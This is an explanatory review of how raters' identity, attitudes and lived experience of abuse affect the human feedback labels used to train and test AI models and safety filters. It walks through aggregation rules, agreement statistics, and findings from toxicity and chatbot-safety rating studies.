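# Rater identity and lived experience in the feedback labels that train AI

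## How raters' judgments become a training signal

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge text. A rater reads a social media comment or a chatbot's reply and records whether it is toxic, offensive or unsafe, or which of two replies is better. Developers use these judgments, called feedback labels, to train and test models and the filters around them. Raters often disagree about the same text, and their judgments vary partly with their identity and experiences. Researchers have therefore asked whose labels an AI system should learn from, and whether the judgments of people who have lived through a harm should count for more in deciding how bad it is.

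Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual training method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicting answers as noisy measurements of a single truth.

### From the rater's screen to the trained model

In a hypothetical example, a user asks a chatbot for a funny nickname for the new Roma family on their street, and the developer samples three replies from the model. The first offers a nickname that most readers would take for a harmless joke but some Roma readers know as a coded slur. The second makes a pun on the street's name, and the third refuses.

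A rater usually sees two replies at a time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, shows an early screen from the AI company Anthropic, on which the rater chats with the model and then picks one of two answers at the bottom of the page. Some early projects let raters grade the choice on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other. The developers then reduced these grades to a win or loss before training, so a rater who was appalled by one reply and a rater who found the other a bit funnier produced the same label. The label also records only which reply the rater preferred, so a bad reply still wins if the other is worse.

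Raters can instead score each reply by itself. In *SURE* (2026), a framework for building safety data, crowdworkers first check that a reply is good enough to assess, then give it a safety score, with 1 or above counting as safe. The scored replies are also used in preference training, just as pairwise choices can be.

Where several raters have judged the same item, the developer needs an aggregation rule, such as a majority vote or an average, to turn their labels into one training signal. The developer then trains a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number. The standard link between that number and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

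P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two replies, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P(winner preferred to loser) over all the comparisons. Each comparison adds one term, which does not depend on who made the choice. Weighted versions of the sum exist, but this is the default. If three of five raters prefer the nickname to the pun, the difference in rewards that best fits those five choices is ln(3/2), or about 0.41.

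In the last step, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the language model toward high-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues set out, training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(β × reward gap), where β measures how strongly training favours higher-scoring replies. With β at 5, the 0.41 gap from a 3–2 split multiplies the odds by about 7.6. If a model used to produce the nickname and the pun equally often, it would now produce the nickname in 88% of the cases where it gives one of the two.

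The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly to make the preferred replies more likely.

### Where people still do the labelling

Models now produce much of the feedback. In constitutional AI, a technique from Anthropic, people write a list of principles, and a model picks the reply that fits them better. In *Lecture 7* of the course that goes with the textbook, Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at $1 to $10 or more and that of a model's label at under a cent, and describes AI feedback as the default. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes human feedback as the main basis for making models helpful and harmless. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is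 unknown, so outsiders can't tell which description is right.

Company documents show that people still help train and test AI models. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI lists material from human trainers among the training data for its GPT-5.6 models. Raters are sometimes specialists. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work described in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), some by writing ideal answers and some by rating the safety of the model's replies.

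Human labels also train safety classifiers, the filters that sort safe text from unsafe, and serve as the answer key in many benchmarks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that oversight of AI today "bottoms out in human judgement". Using an AI judge doesn't remove the reliance on human raters, because somebody has to check the judge against human labels and choose the people who provide them.

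### What a majority vote removes

Suppose five raters compare all three replies to the nickname request. Three don't know the slur and rank the nickname first, the pun second and the refusal last. The other two know it and rank the pun first, the refusal second and the nickname last.

| Comparison | Votes | Label after a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Nickname against pun | 3–2 | Nickname |
| Nickname against refusal | 3–2 | Nickname |
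| Pun against refusal | 5–0 | Pun |

After the vote, the nickname ranks above every alternative. The right-hand column would be the same if all five raters had preferred the nickname, so a reward model trained on that column cannot learn that two of them objected.

Suppose the developer keeps all fifteen individual choices instead. The nickname wins 6 of its 10 votes, the pun wins 7 of 10 and the refusal wins 2 of 10. According to a theorem given by Halpern and colleagues, Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by the average share of comparisons they win, provided that data is unlimited and the reward model can give each reply any score. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count, and it ranks the pun first. If the developer takes majority votes first, the rule becomes the Copeland rule, which counts the contests each reply wins and ranks the nickname first. Halpern and colleagues report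 that many prominent systems take the majority vote first.

The minority can still lose when every vote is kept. Had the raters compared only the nickname and the pun, the nickname would have won 3–2 under either rule, and the two objections would only have narrowed the gap. Averages also lose information. Severity scores of 1, 1, 2, 5 and 5 have the same mean, 2.8, as scores of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2, but the first group of raters is split over whether the text is vicious, while the second agrees that it is middling.

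### Why raters disagree

Whether the lost votes matter depends on why the raters disagreed. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) separates disagreement that would shrink if raters had more context, expertise or time from disagreement that would remain. The three causes to distinguish here are carelessness, different values, and knowledge that only some raters have.

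Careless raters misclick, or skim for swear words to save time, and so flag a friendly apology with a curse in it while passing a cruel remark in clean language. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on rater disagreement, cite work in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. A majority vote is a sensible remedy for this, since random slips tend to cancel. (A shortcut that most raters share will not cancel.)

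People with different values can both understand a joke and disagree about whether it is acceptable, without either being mistaken. Experts can disagree in this way too. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score the same chatbot replies. Through interviews, they traced the disagreement to different clinical philosophies, such as putting safety first or putting the patient's engagement first. Averaging such scores gives a compromise that none of the three may hold.

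Raters also differ in what they know. Zhang and colleagues list coded words, deliberate misspellings and new slang among the things that only some raters understand. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that RLHF assumes raters can recognise good behaviour when they see it, but a rater who has never met a coded slur can't recognise it. When most raters don't know the slur, a majority vote makes the problem worse, and adding raters makes it worse still. If 40% of the available raters know the slur, the chance that a random panel has an informed majority falls from about 32% with five raters to about 2% with 101.

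In principle, these causes can be told apart. A careless rater may well change the label when shown the same text a week later. An uninformed rater will stop disagreeing once the slur is explained, if ignorance was the whole problem. If the rater replies that the word is still just a joke, the disagreement is about values. Lived experience is harder to classify because it can affect a rater's knowledge or values. Zhang and colleagues treat it as a kind of expertise in one place and as something that shapes personal opinion in another. Someone who has suffered abuse may know what a phrase usually leads to, or may set a lower threshold for what people should have to put up with, or both. The case for deferring to that person depends on which of these applies.

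### Four facts about a rater

Studies in this area describe raters in several ways that sound alike. The descriptions include group membership, such as being Roma, and attitudes, such as believing that people take jokes too seriously. They also include whether a rater has seen others abused or has been abused personally, and only being abused personally is lived experience of the abuse.

Any of them can occur without the others. A Roma man may have grown up somewhere he met no hostility. A content moderator who is not Roma may have read thousands of anti-Roma posts without being the target of one. A woman whose neighbours shouted the slur at her may still think platforms delete too much. The subject of the abuse also matters, since a man whose classmates bullied him over his weight has been a target of abuse but may know nothing about the slur.

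Whether a rater is in-group or out-group depends on the text. A Roma rater is in-group for a nickname that attacks Roma people and out-group for a joke about Sikhs.

Researchers often record only one of the four, typically group membership, because it is the easiest to ask about. A gap between Roma and other raters might come from experience of abuse or from attitudes that are more common in one group, and it is impossible to tell which from the data. Xu and Jurgens also warn against drawing conclusions about an individual member from a group average. Zhang and colleagues report that raters on crowdsourcing platforms commonly misstate their background to qualify for more work, so the records can also be wrong.

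### Measures of difference and agreement

An odds ratio compares the odds that two groups give a label. Suppose 60 of 100 raters who have been targets of abuse call a comment toxic, and 40 of 100 other raters do. The odds are 60/40 = 1.5 in the first group and 40/60 = 0.67 in the second, so the odds ratio is 2.25. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The first group is 1.5 times as likely to call the comment toxic, though people often misread an odds ratio of 2.25 as "more than twice as likely". Rates of 4.4% and 2% give the same odds ratio, so it means little without the underlying rates.

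Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement after allowing for chance. It equals 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). Suppose two raters label ten comments. They both call one toxic and seven fine, and they split on two, so they agree 80% of the time. But 16 of their 20 labels are "fine", so two of those labels drawn at random would differ only 33.7% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.337, or about 0.41. If they had agreed on four toxic comments and four fine ones, with the same two splits, alpha would have been 0.62. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and raters who disagree more than expected by chance get a negative value, as the psychiatrists did on one of the factors they scored. The 71–77% agreement that OpenAI reports among its clinicians is a raw percentage, so it isn't comparable with an alpha.

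The share of variance explained is the fraction of the spread in scores that some fact about the raters accounts for. Suppose equal numbers of targets of abuse and other raters score a comment from 1 to 5. The targets average 3.5 and the others 3.0, with a variance of 1 inside each group. Each group's average is 0.25 from the overall mean, so the difference between groups adds 0.25², or 0.0625, to the variance, for a total of 1.0625. Having been a target therefore explains about 6% of the variance. The half-point gap may be real and important, but knowing which group a rater belongs to would hardly help anyone guess that rater's score.

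Mixed-effects regression deals with the fact that labels come in clumps. If 50 raters each score the same 100 texts, there are 5,000 scores but only 50 people, and some of those people are harsh about everything. A simple version of the model is:

score = overall average + b × (rater has been a target) + rater's severity + text's harshness + leftover noise

The coefficient b is a fixed effect, the average difference the researcher wants to estimate. The rater and text terms are random effects, which the model treats as draws from a bell curve. If 25 of the 50 raters have been targets, severity has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, then the standard error of b is about 0.14. An analyst who treated the scores as independent would get about 0.03 and would find "significant" differences too often.

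The random effects also limit how much the model infers from a few scores. With the same numbers, the estimate keeps about 43% of a rater's apparent severity if they have scored three texts, and about 99% if they have scored 300. Xu and Jurgens call this partial pooling.

A researcher can add a term for cases where the text attacks the rater's own group. This term captures a rater-by-item interaction, a difference that appears only on some texts, whereas b captures a general tendency of former targets to score everything higher. The researcher can also add terms for attitudes and for having witnessed abuse. For yes-or-no labels, the same kind of model uses the logarithm of the odds, and e raised to a coefficient is an odds ratio. But regression can't separate the effects of two traits that always occur together in the sample, such as being Roma and having been a target of abuse in a study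 where every Roma rater has been a target and no other rater has.

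## Surveys relating ratings to identity, attitudes and experience of abuse

Surveys are the simplest way to look for links between people's ratings and their identity, attitudes and experience of abuse. Each rater judges a batch of texts and answers some personal questions. Researchers then use regression to estimate how much more harshly or leniently raters with each characteristic judge the texts.

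### Targets and witnesses of abusive comments

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reports ratings of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the forum 4chan. The 17,280 raters, all living in the United States, each judged 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The researchers used Perspective, an automatic toxicity filter from Google, to help choose the comments. They took extra comments from the score ranges where raters in a pilot had disagreed most, so the results describe mostly borderline material.

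In the regression, a comment counted as toxic if the rater rated it "moderately toxic" or above. Each odds ratio in the table compares two kinds of rater who are alike in every other recorded respect. The last column shows what share of comments the first kind would call toxic if the second kind called 20% of them toxic.

| Rater | Compared with | Odds ratio | Share called toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
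| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.840 | 32% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.644 | 29% |
| Has been a target | Has not | 1.483 | 27% |
| Advanced degree | High school only | 1.365 | 25% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.330 | 25% |
| Ethnic or racial minority | Not a minority | 1.126 | 22% |
| Has witnessed toxic comments | Has not | 0.780 | 16% |
| Thinks the sender should deal with toxic comments | Thinks bystanders should | 0.619 | 13% |

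The 29% or so of raters who said they had been targets rated more harshly than those who had not, while the 77% who said they had seen such comments rated less harshly. The 95% intervals for the two ratios are narrow, at roughly 1.43 to 1.53 for targets and 0.75 to 0.81 for witnesses. Many raters are both, and for them the ratios multiply to 1.16, so they are only a little harsher than raters who are neither.

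Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who have been targets of abuse empathise with those a comment might hurt, while people who have witnessed abuse compare each new comment with worse ones and judge it acceptable. Both explanations are guesses, since the survey did not measure empathy or desensitisation.

The questions about abuse also came after the rating task. Raters said whether they had ever seen, or personally been the target of, comments similar to the ones in the survey. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the comments may have influenced the answers. The problem looks worst for witnesses. A rater who got 20 mild comments has almost certainly seen similar ones before, whereas a rater who got a vile batch may truthfully answer no. Witnesses would then look lenient even if seeing abuse had no effect on anyone's ratings. The regression can't rule this out because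 it has no term for how harsh each rater's batch was.

The bias could raise or lower the 1.483 for targets. Someone who has just called a dozen comments toxic may more easily remember being attacked, which would raise the figure. But someone whose batch was unusually vile may never have received anything similar, which would lower it.

The table's ratio of 1.644 for LGBTQ+ raters means that they call more comments toxic overall, even when their answer to the question about being a target is held constant. It doesn't show that they are better at spotting attacks on LGBTQ+ people, because the regression doesn't account for whom a comment attacks. The same goes for religious raters, who have the highest ratio. They were also more likely to label the comments they found toxic as profane or threatening, which looks more like a low general threshold than special knowledge of anti-religious abuse.

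There is a similar hint for past targets of abuse. Among comments they found toxic, their odds of seeing a threat were 1.59 times those of other raters, but their odds of seeing an attack on someone's identity were only 1.16 times as high. If being attacked mainly taught people to recognise coded bigotry, the gap would probably be wider for identity attacks than for threats. This evidence is weak because the survey didn't ask what kind of abuse the targets had suffered.

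### Attitudes can matter more than group membership

The last row of the table compares raters by their opinion on who should deal with toxic comments. Those who wanted the police to do it had about twice the odds of calling a comment toxic as those who left it to the sender. This gap was wider than the one between targets of abuse and other raters.

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured attitudes much more thoroughly. In its first study, 641 American raters scored 15 hand-picked posts for offensiveness and racism, then filled in questionnaires about free speech, empathy, tradition and race. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find the five anti-Black posts less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, so scores on that scale account for about 26% of the variance in raters' average ratings of those posts.

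The rater's own race mattered much less. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5, and White raters gave them 3.59. Race accounted for about 1% of the variation in scores, a figure that is low partly because only 13% of the raters were Black. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts.

The correlation for racist beliefs is not very surprising, because raters who agree with a post will be reluctant to call it offensive. The scale measures, among other things, whether people deny that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts complains that there is no white history month. Raters also filled in the questionnaires after the rating task, so the task could have influenced their answers.

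The pattern changed for posts in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. Raters with more racist beliefs tended to score these posts as *more* racist, although the correlation was only 0.09. In a second study with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservative raters found posts in the dialect more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. Sap and colleagues found no effect of the rater's race on these posts in either study.

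A single severity score would therefore misdescribe these raters. Someone who is lenient about anti-Black posts and harsh about Black speech might get an average score, but a filter trained on that person's labels would miss some anti-Black posts and wrongly flag some Black speech.

### Demographic groups and chatbot conversations

The best-known data of this kind for AI systems come from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). People chatted with a chatbot and tried to provoke it into unsafe replies, and raters then judged its last reply. Raters in the United States and India each judged some of 990 conversations. A separate pool of 123 American raters each judged all of the other 350. The researchers discarded 19 of these 123 for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

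Raters answered between 16 and 24 questions about each reply, on subjects including violence, bias, misinformation, politics and brand promotion. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall label for the conversation was "unsafe". This rule magnifies small differences between raters. A rater with a 2% chance of answering "yes" to each of 16 questions, independently of the others, would label 28% of conversations unsafe. A rater with a 3% chance would label 39% unsafe.

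The DICES survey recorded raters' race, gender, age and education but not whether they had experienced abuse. Aroyo and colleagues used demographics as "proxies for social experiences that are difficult to measure directly". DICES can therefore show that groups differ, but not that experience of abuse is the reason.

The standard illustration of such differences is the conversation that opens *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), an analysis of the DICES data by Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues. The user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user gets back. Of 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 25 White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters.

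A gap like this could easily change a training label. A majority of five randomly drawn raters would call the conversation unsafe about 25% of the time if they came from a population that voted like the White raters, and about 84% of the time if they came from one that voted like the Black raters.

The gap is uncertain because the groups are small, with a rough 95% interval of 7 to 60 percentage points. Homan and colleagues also picked this conversation from a set of 350 as an illustration. Even if Black and White raters judged every conversation alike, chance would produce a gap this wide in about 2% of the conversations that divided raters as evenly as this one.

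Homan and colleagues suggest that Black raters were more sensitive to the word "lynching" because of generations of racial violence. That is plausible, but knowing about that violence isn't the same as lived experience. A Black rater may know the history from relatives or school, and a White rater who has studied it may react the same way. The data don't record what any of the raters knew.

### Effects that depend on combinations of characteristics

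A single conversation can't show a general pattern, so Homan and colleagues also fitted a multilevel model to all 101,286 ratings that 252 raters gave to the 1,340 conversations. In simplified form, it is:

tendency to say "unsafe" = race × (gender + age + education + phase) + rater's severity + conversation's harshness + leftover noise

"Phase" is the round of data collection, and the multiplication sign means that the effect of gender, for example, can differ between racial groups. Effects that depend on a combination of characteristics are called intersectional. The researchers used Bayesian methods, which start from rough assumptions about the size of each effect and update them with the data. This gives a credible interval for each effect, a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model is right.

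In this model, race by itself had no clear effect, but some combinations of race and gender did. The extra term for being both East Asian and a woman was an odds ratio of 0.465 (credible interval 0.232 to 0.928). Multiplying it by the separate terms for being East Asian (0.874) and being a woman (1.274) gives East Asian women about half White men's odds of leaning toward "unsafe" in the first phase. The same calculation gives South Asian women about 2.5 times White men's odds, but the credible interval for their extra term (0.873 to 2.826) includes 1, which would mean no effect.

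The finding that race has no clear effect by itself depends on the model used. In a simpler model without combinations, South Asian raters had about 3.1 times the odds of White raters. Neither model accounts for country, and raters in India took part in two of the three phases, so some of the apparent effect of being South Asian may come from living in India.

Another model included experts' ratings of how harmful each conversation was. For Indigenous women of average age and education, the estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while for similar White women it rose by only 11 points. This rater-by-item interaction is more interesting than a general tendency to be harsh. But the study had only ten Indigenous raters, from groups as different as Native Hawaiians and Indigenous Mexicans. Homan and colleagues also report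 that less educated Indigenous raters were especially likely to say "unsafe". They estimate an odds ratio of 3.12, but its interval runs from 0.79 to 15.7, so the effect could go in either direction.

Age had the clearest effect. Younger raters were more likely to call conversations unsafe, with the odds falling by about a third for each step up the model's age scale. The pattern reversed for the conversation about the lynching tree, which 67% of Generation X and older raters called unsafe, compared with 55% of Generation Z. Choosing younger raters to get a stricter panel would have made the panel more lenient on this conversation.

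Together, all these characteristics improved the model only slightly. A version with only a baseline for each rater and each conversation accounted for 58.8% of the variance, and adding demographics and their combinations raised that to 60.4%. The raters' baselines still varied almost as much as before, so the recorded demographics did not explain most of the difference between harsh and lenient raters. Without the baselines, the demographic terms and the phase of data collection together account for close to 30% of the variance, but Homan and colleagues don't give a separate figure for demographics.

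### Raters who were judging something else

Some of the disagreement in DICES came from raters who had misread the task. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to infer each rater's personal rules from the labels alone. They had language models list features that a conversation might have, such as "the user asks for advice" or "the model changes the subject", and mark which conversations had them. A simple algorithm then searched for combinations of features that predicted when a given rater would say "unsafe". The researchers compared these rules with those inferred from safety experts' labels.

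Raters were asked to judge the chatbot's reply, but some labelled a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded well. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues attribute these two objections to gaps in the instructions, which didn't say whether a polite deflection was good enough.

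Their analysis used the labels of all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had discarded, so some of the misreadings may come from people whose work had already failed a quality check. The finding still matters for any comparison between groups. In the lynching tree conversation, the user raised the subject. A rater who was judging the user would have said "unsafe" whatever the chatbot replied, and if such raters were more common in one group, the groups' ratings would have differed even if their values and knowledge were the same.

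Oesterling and colleagues also looked for rules that separated whole groups. Millennials had a rule that older raters lacked, and it picked out a conversation in which a user argued that the Earth is flat and the chatbot kindly changed the subject to Mount Everest. Most millennials called this unsafe, and older raters were more inclined to accept it. Raters with a college education, unlike those with less schooling, objected to a chatbot that suggested tea for a cough. For most groups, the rules picked out conversations that the group found unsafe but most raters overall found safe, so a majority vote would have removed the objection from the training data. The researchers say they are not claiming that identity causes these differences. The rules also cannot show whether a group objected because it knew more or because it was less tolerant.

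### Small effects in judgments of prompts

A more recent survey, *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), asked about abuse as well as demographics. In it, 100 American raters each scored all 150 requests to an AI assistant from 0 to 100 for harmfulness, assuming the assistant would give a helpful and accurate answer. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top. A language model wrote the requests, and the researchers selected mainly borderline ones.

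The raters had answered the demographic questions, including one about their experience of online toxicity, in an earlier qualifying task. The requests therefore can't have influenced those answers, as the rated material might have in the survey by Kumar and colleagues. Before scoring, the raters also completed questionnaires about their morals, values and empathy, and the researchers reduced the responses to three factors.

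Experience of online toxicity was among the strongest predictors of higher harm scores, along with frequent use of social media. Men, liberals and more educated raters tended to give lower scores. Taken together, however, these traits explained very little of the variance:

| What the model knows | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Rater traits | 2.3% |
| Rater traits and their combinations | 6.9% |
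| Features of the request | 27.3% |
| Features of the request, rater traits and interactions between them | About 30% |

The features of a request include the kind of harm involved, such as self-harm or crime, and the values at stake.

A trait can have a consistent effect and still explain little of the variance in ratings, because much of that variance comes from differences between requests. Nearly everybody scores a bomb threat higher than a recipe, for example. Suppose differences between requests make up 30% of the variance, differences in raters' general severity make up 10%, and the rest is noise or reactions to particular requests. Unless they are combined with features of the request, raters' traits could then explain at most 10% of the variance, so 2.3% would be nearly a quarter of what they could explain. Li and colleagues make the same point about their own figure.

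The 26% of variation that racist beliefs explained in the study by Sap and colleagues isn't comparable with the 2.3% in the PluriHarms survey. Sap and colleagues averaged each rater's scores for five similar posts before calculating the correlation. Averaging removes the differences between posts and much of the noise, so a trait can explain a larger share of the variation that remains. They also chose posts on which racist beliefs were likely to matter, whereas the PluriHarms requests covered subjects as varied as fraud and copyright. If a trait raises scores on some subjects and lowers them on others, its effects may cancel out in a mixed set.

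The 1.483 for past targets is also small by this measure. If raters who had never been targets called 20% of comments toxic and past targets called 27% toxic, whether a rater had been a target would explain about 0.6% of the variance in the labels. That fits another result from Kumar and colleagues, who improved a toxicity filter far more by adjusting it to individuals than to demographic groups.

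A small effect can still change what a model learns. An odds ratio of 1.483 raises the chance of calling a comment toxic from 45% to 55%. If a developer took a majority vote among a thousand people, the label would almost certainly be "not toxic" at 45% and "toxic" at 55%. On comments with lopsided votes, the same odds ratio would not change the label. Developers therefore need to know how many of their items divide raters almost evenly, which the variance explained doesn't show.

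The PluriHarms survey's regression on traits also gave a baseline to each request but not to each rater, so it treated one person's 150 scores as independent. If lasting differences between raters in severity made up 10% of the variance that remained after allowing for the requests, the true standard errors would be about four times as large as the model's. Li and colleagues report that 10 of their 13 trait measures were significant, but some of those might not be after correcting for these differences. The survey by Kumar and colleagues is stronger in this respect because it had many more raters and its model allowed for extra variation between them.

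The two surveys also differ on several traits. Religion and sexual orientation had the largest effects in the table from Kumar and colleagues, but neither they nor race were selected as predictors in the PluriHarms model of traits. Raters with more education had higher odds of calling a comment toxic but gave requests lower harm scores. These differences may arise because a rude comment and a request for dangerous information raise different worries. The PluriHarms sample of 100 raters may also be too small to detect an effect of religion. Raters who weren't straight reported more experience of online toxicity (the correlation was 0.26), so the measure of that experience may already account for some of the effect of sexual orientation.

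Race and sexual orientation did matter for some subjects. For example, straight raters gave slightly less weight than others to discrimination and slightly more to harm to children. These interactions were tiny, about 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations each, and Li and colleagues tested many of them.

### Three measures of experience

"Experience of abuse" means something different in each of these surveys.

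| Measure | What it records | When raters answered | Link with harsher ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, in Kumar and colleagues | Whether the rater has ever received comments like those in the survey | After rating | Positive |
| Witness, in Kumar and colleagues | Whether the rater has ever seen comments like those in the survey | After rating | Negative |
| Toxicity experience, in Li and colleagues | How much online toxicity the rater has experienced, from low to high | Before rating | Positive |

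Only the question about being a target comes close to measuring lived experience, and even that groups someone who once received a rude reply with someone who endured years of threats. The toxicity measure does record degree, but it is a single scale. Li and colleagues describe high scorers as people with greater "exposure", which includes both people who were attacked and people who saw others attacked.

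The difference between coming across abusive comments and being attacked would matter to a developer who wanted to recruit raters with experience of abuse. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, the 77% of raters who had come across abusive comments were more lenient than those who had not, while the 29% who had been attacked were harsher than the rest. If a survey combines the two kinds of experience, its result depends partly on how many raters of each kind it includes.

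All three measures are self-reported, so they depend on what each rater counts as abuse. Suppose two women have received the same ten messages, and one thinks three were abusive while the other thinks none were. The first will probably report that she has been a target and also call more of the comments in a survey toxic. Raters who report past abuse would therefore rate comments more harshly on average, even if being attacked had changed nobody's judgment. Asking about abuse before the rating task, as Li and colleagues did, doesn't solve this problem, because raters apply the same threshold to both sets of questions.

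Other factors could produce the same correlation. People who argue about politics online may attract more abuse and also hold stronger views about what others should be allowed to say. The regressions control for age, education and some attitudes, but they can't control for factors that nobody measured. Some past targets may also have chosen not to take part, since Kumar and colleagues warned people in advance that the comments might bring back bad memories and let them decline. The people most affected by abuse may therefore be missing from the data, in which case the average for past targets is weak evidence of how they would rate comments.

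Past targets of abuse may notice real harm that others miss, or they may see hostility in harmless remarks. Either would raise the odds ratio, so a harsher rating isn't necessarily a better one. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know whom each text attacks and whether the rater has suffered that kind of abuse. None of these surveys matched raters to texts in that way.

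## Comparisons of targeted groups with outsiders on the same texts

To find out whether people notice attacks on their own group that others overlook, researchers have to give the same texts to members of that group and to outsiders. If the two sets of raters differ on texts about the group but agree on everything else, the difference can't be due to one set being harsher overall.

### Small averages and wide splits

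*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared ratings from three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35, recruited by a contractor. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither. Each pool supplied five ratings for each of the same 25,500 comments from a defunct news-commenting platform. The researchers selected the comments so that a third mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither.

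Raters scored toxicity as −2 (very toxic), −1 (toxic), 0 (unsure) or 1 (not toxic), and judged four other qualities on shorter scales. The table's middle columns show the control pool's odds of giving a label divided by the other pool's odds. The last two columns show how often the pools' average scores for a comment differed by a point or more.

| Label | Control odds ÷ LGBTQ odds | Control odds ÷ African American odds | Control and LGBTQ pools split | Control and African American pools split |
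|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) | 12.5% | 12.4% |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The average differences in toxicity are tiny. If the LGBTQ pool called comments toxic 20% of the time, the control pool would do so 19.3% of the time. The widest gap is for threats, as it was for past targets of abuse in the survey by Kumar and colleagues, but the pools in this study hardly ever disagreed about threats.

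An average can hide many disagreements. Suppose one pool scores 60 of 1,000 comments a point more harshly than the other, the other pool scores a different 60 a point more harshly, and they agree on the rest. The average difference is zero, but filters trained on the two pools' labels would be trained on different scores for 120 comments. In the actual data, too, disagreements ran about equally in both directions. Of the comments on which the pools differed by a point or more, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the pools' averages matched exactly.

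Some of these splits must be luck, because panels of five are small. If 40% of people in every pool would call a comment toxic and 60% would call it not toxic, two panels of five would still differ by a point or more about 10% of the time. If only 10% would call it toxic, the panels would differ that much about 1% of the time. Comments about race and sexuality probably divide people within every pool, so they would produce a disproportionate share of splits even if the pools had identical views. The 71% is therefore weaker evidence of a difference between groups than it looks.

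Chance disagreement shouldn't make one pool consistently harsher, however, and the control pool found more toxicity in the disputed comments. Among the comments on which the control and African American pools disagreed, 7.2% were toxic by the control pool's average scores and 4.5% by the African American pool's. For the comments on which the control and LGBTQ pools disagreed, the figures were 6.6% and 5.3%. Goyal and colleagues warn against reading these differences as statistically significant. Still, the figures suggest that outsiders were often the harsher raters where the pools disagreed most, even though the LGBTQ pool was slightly harsher overall.

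Two features of the design may have made the pools look more alike than they are. The odds ratios cover all the comments, but the researchers chose only a third of them for mentioning a given pool's own group, so the rest dilute any difference on that third. Candidates also had to pass a 50-question test on recognising toxicity. The test avoided ambiguous examples about the two groups, but it could still have removed people with unusual ideas of what is toxic.

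### Missed and amplified harm

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, name the two directions of disagreement. Missed harm is what in-group raters see and out-group raters don't, as when outsiders take a coded slur for a harmless nickname. Amplified harm is what outsiders see in something the in-group considers benign. The names imply that the in-group is right, which is disputed, but they are still useful for saying which group judged a text more harshly.

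The dataset has 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Three in-group and three out-group raters, all living in the United States, scored each post from 1 to 5, and scores above 3 counted as toxic. All the posts were machine-written. The researchers took 2,520 statements from an older dataset, then had GPT-4o write a comment before and a comment after them, which gave another 4,302 posts with some context.

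The in-group and out-group labels differed on 27.5% of posts. Overall, outsiders amplified harm more often than they missed it, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. They also did so in posts about Black people. They more often missed harm in posts about Asian people, and the two kinds of disagreement were closer to balanced for the other three groups. A developer who relied on outsiders would therefore get labels that are too strict for some groups and too lenient for another by the in-group's standard, and no single adjustment for severity would correct both.

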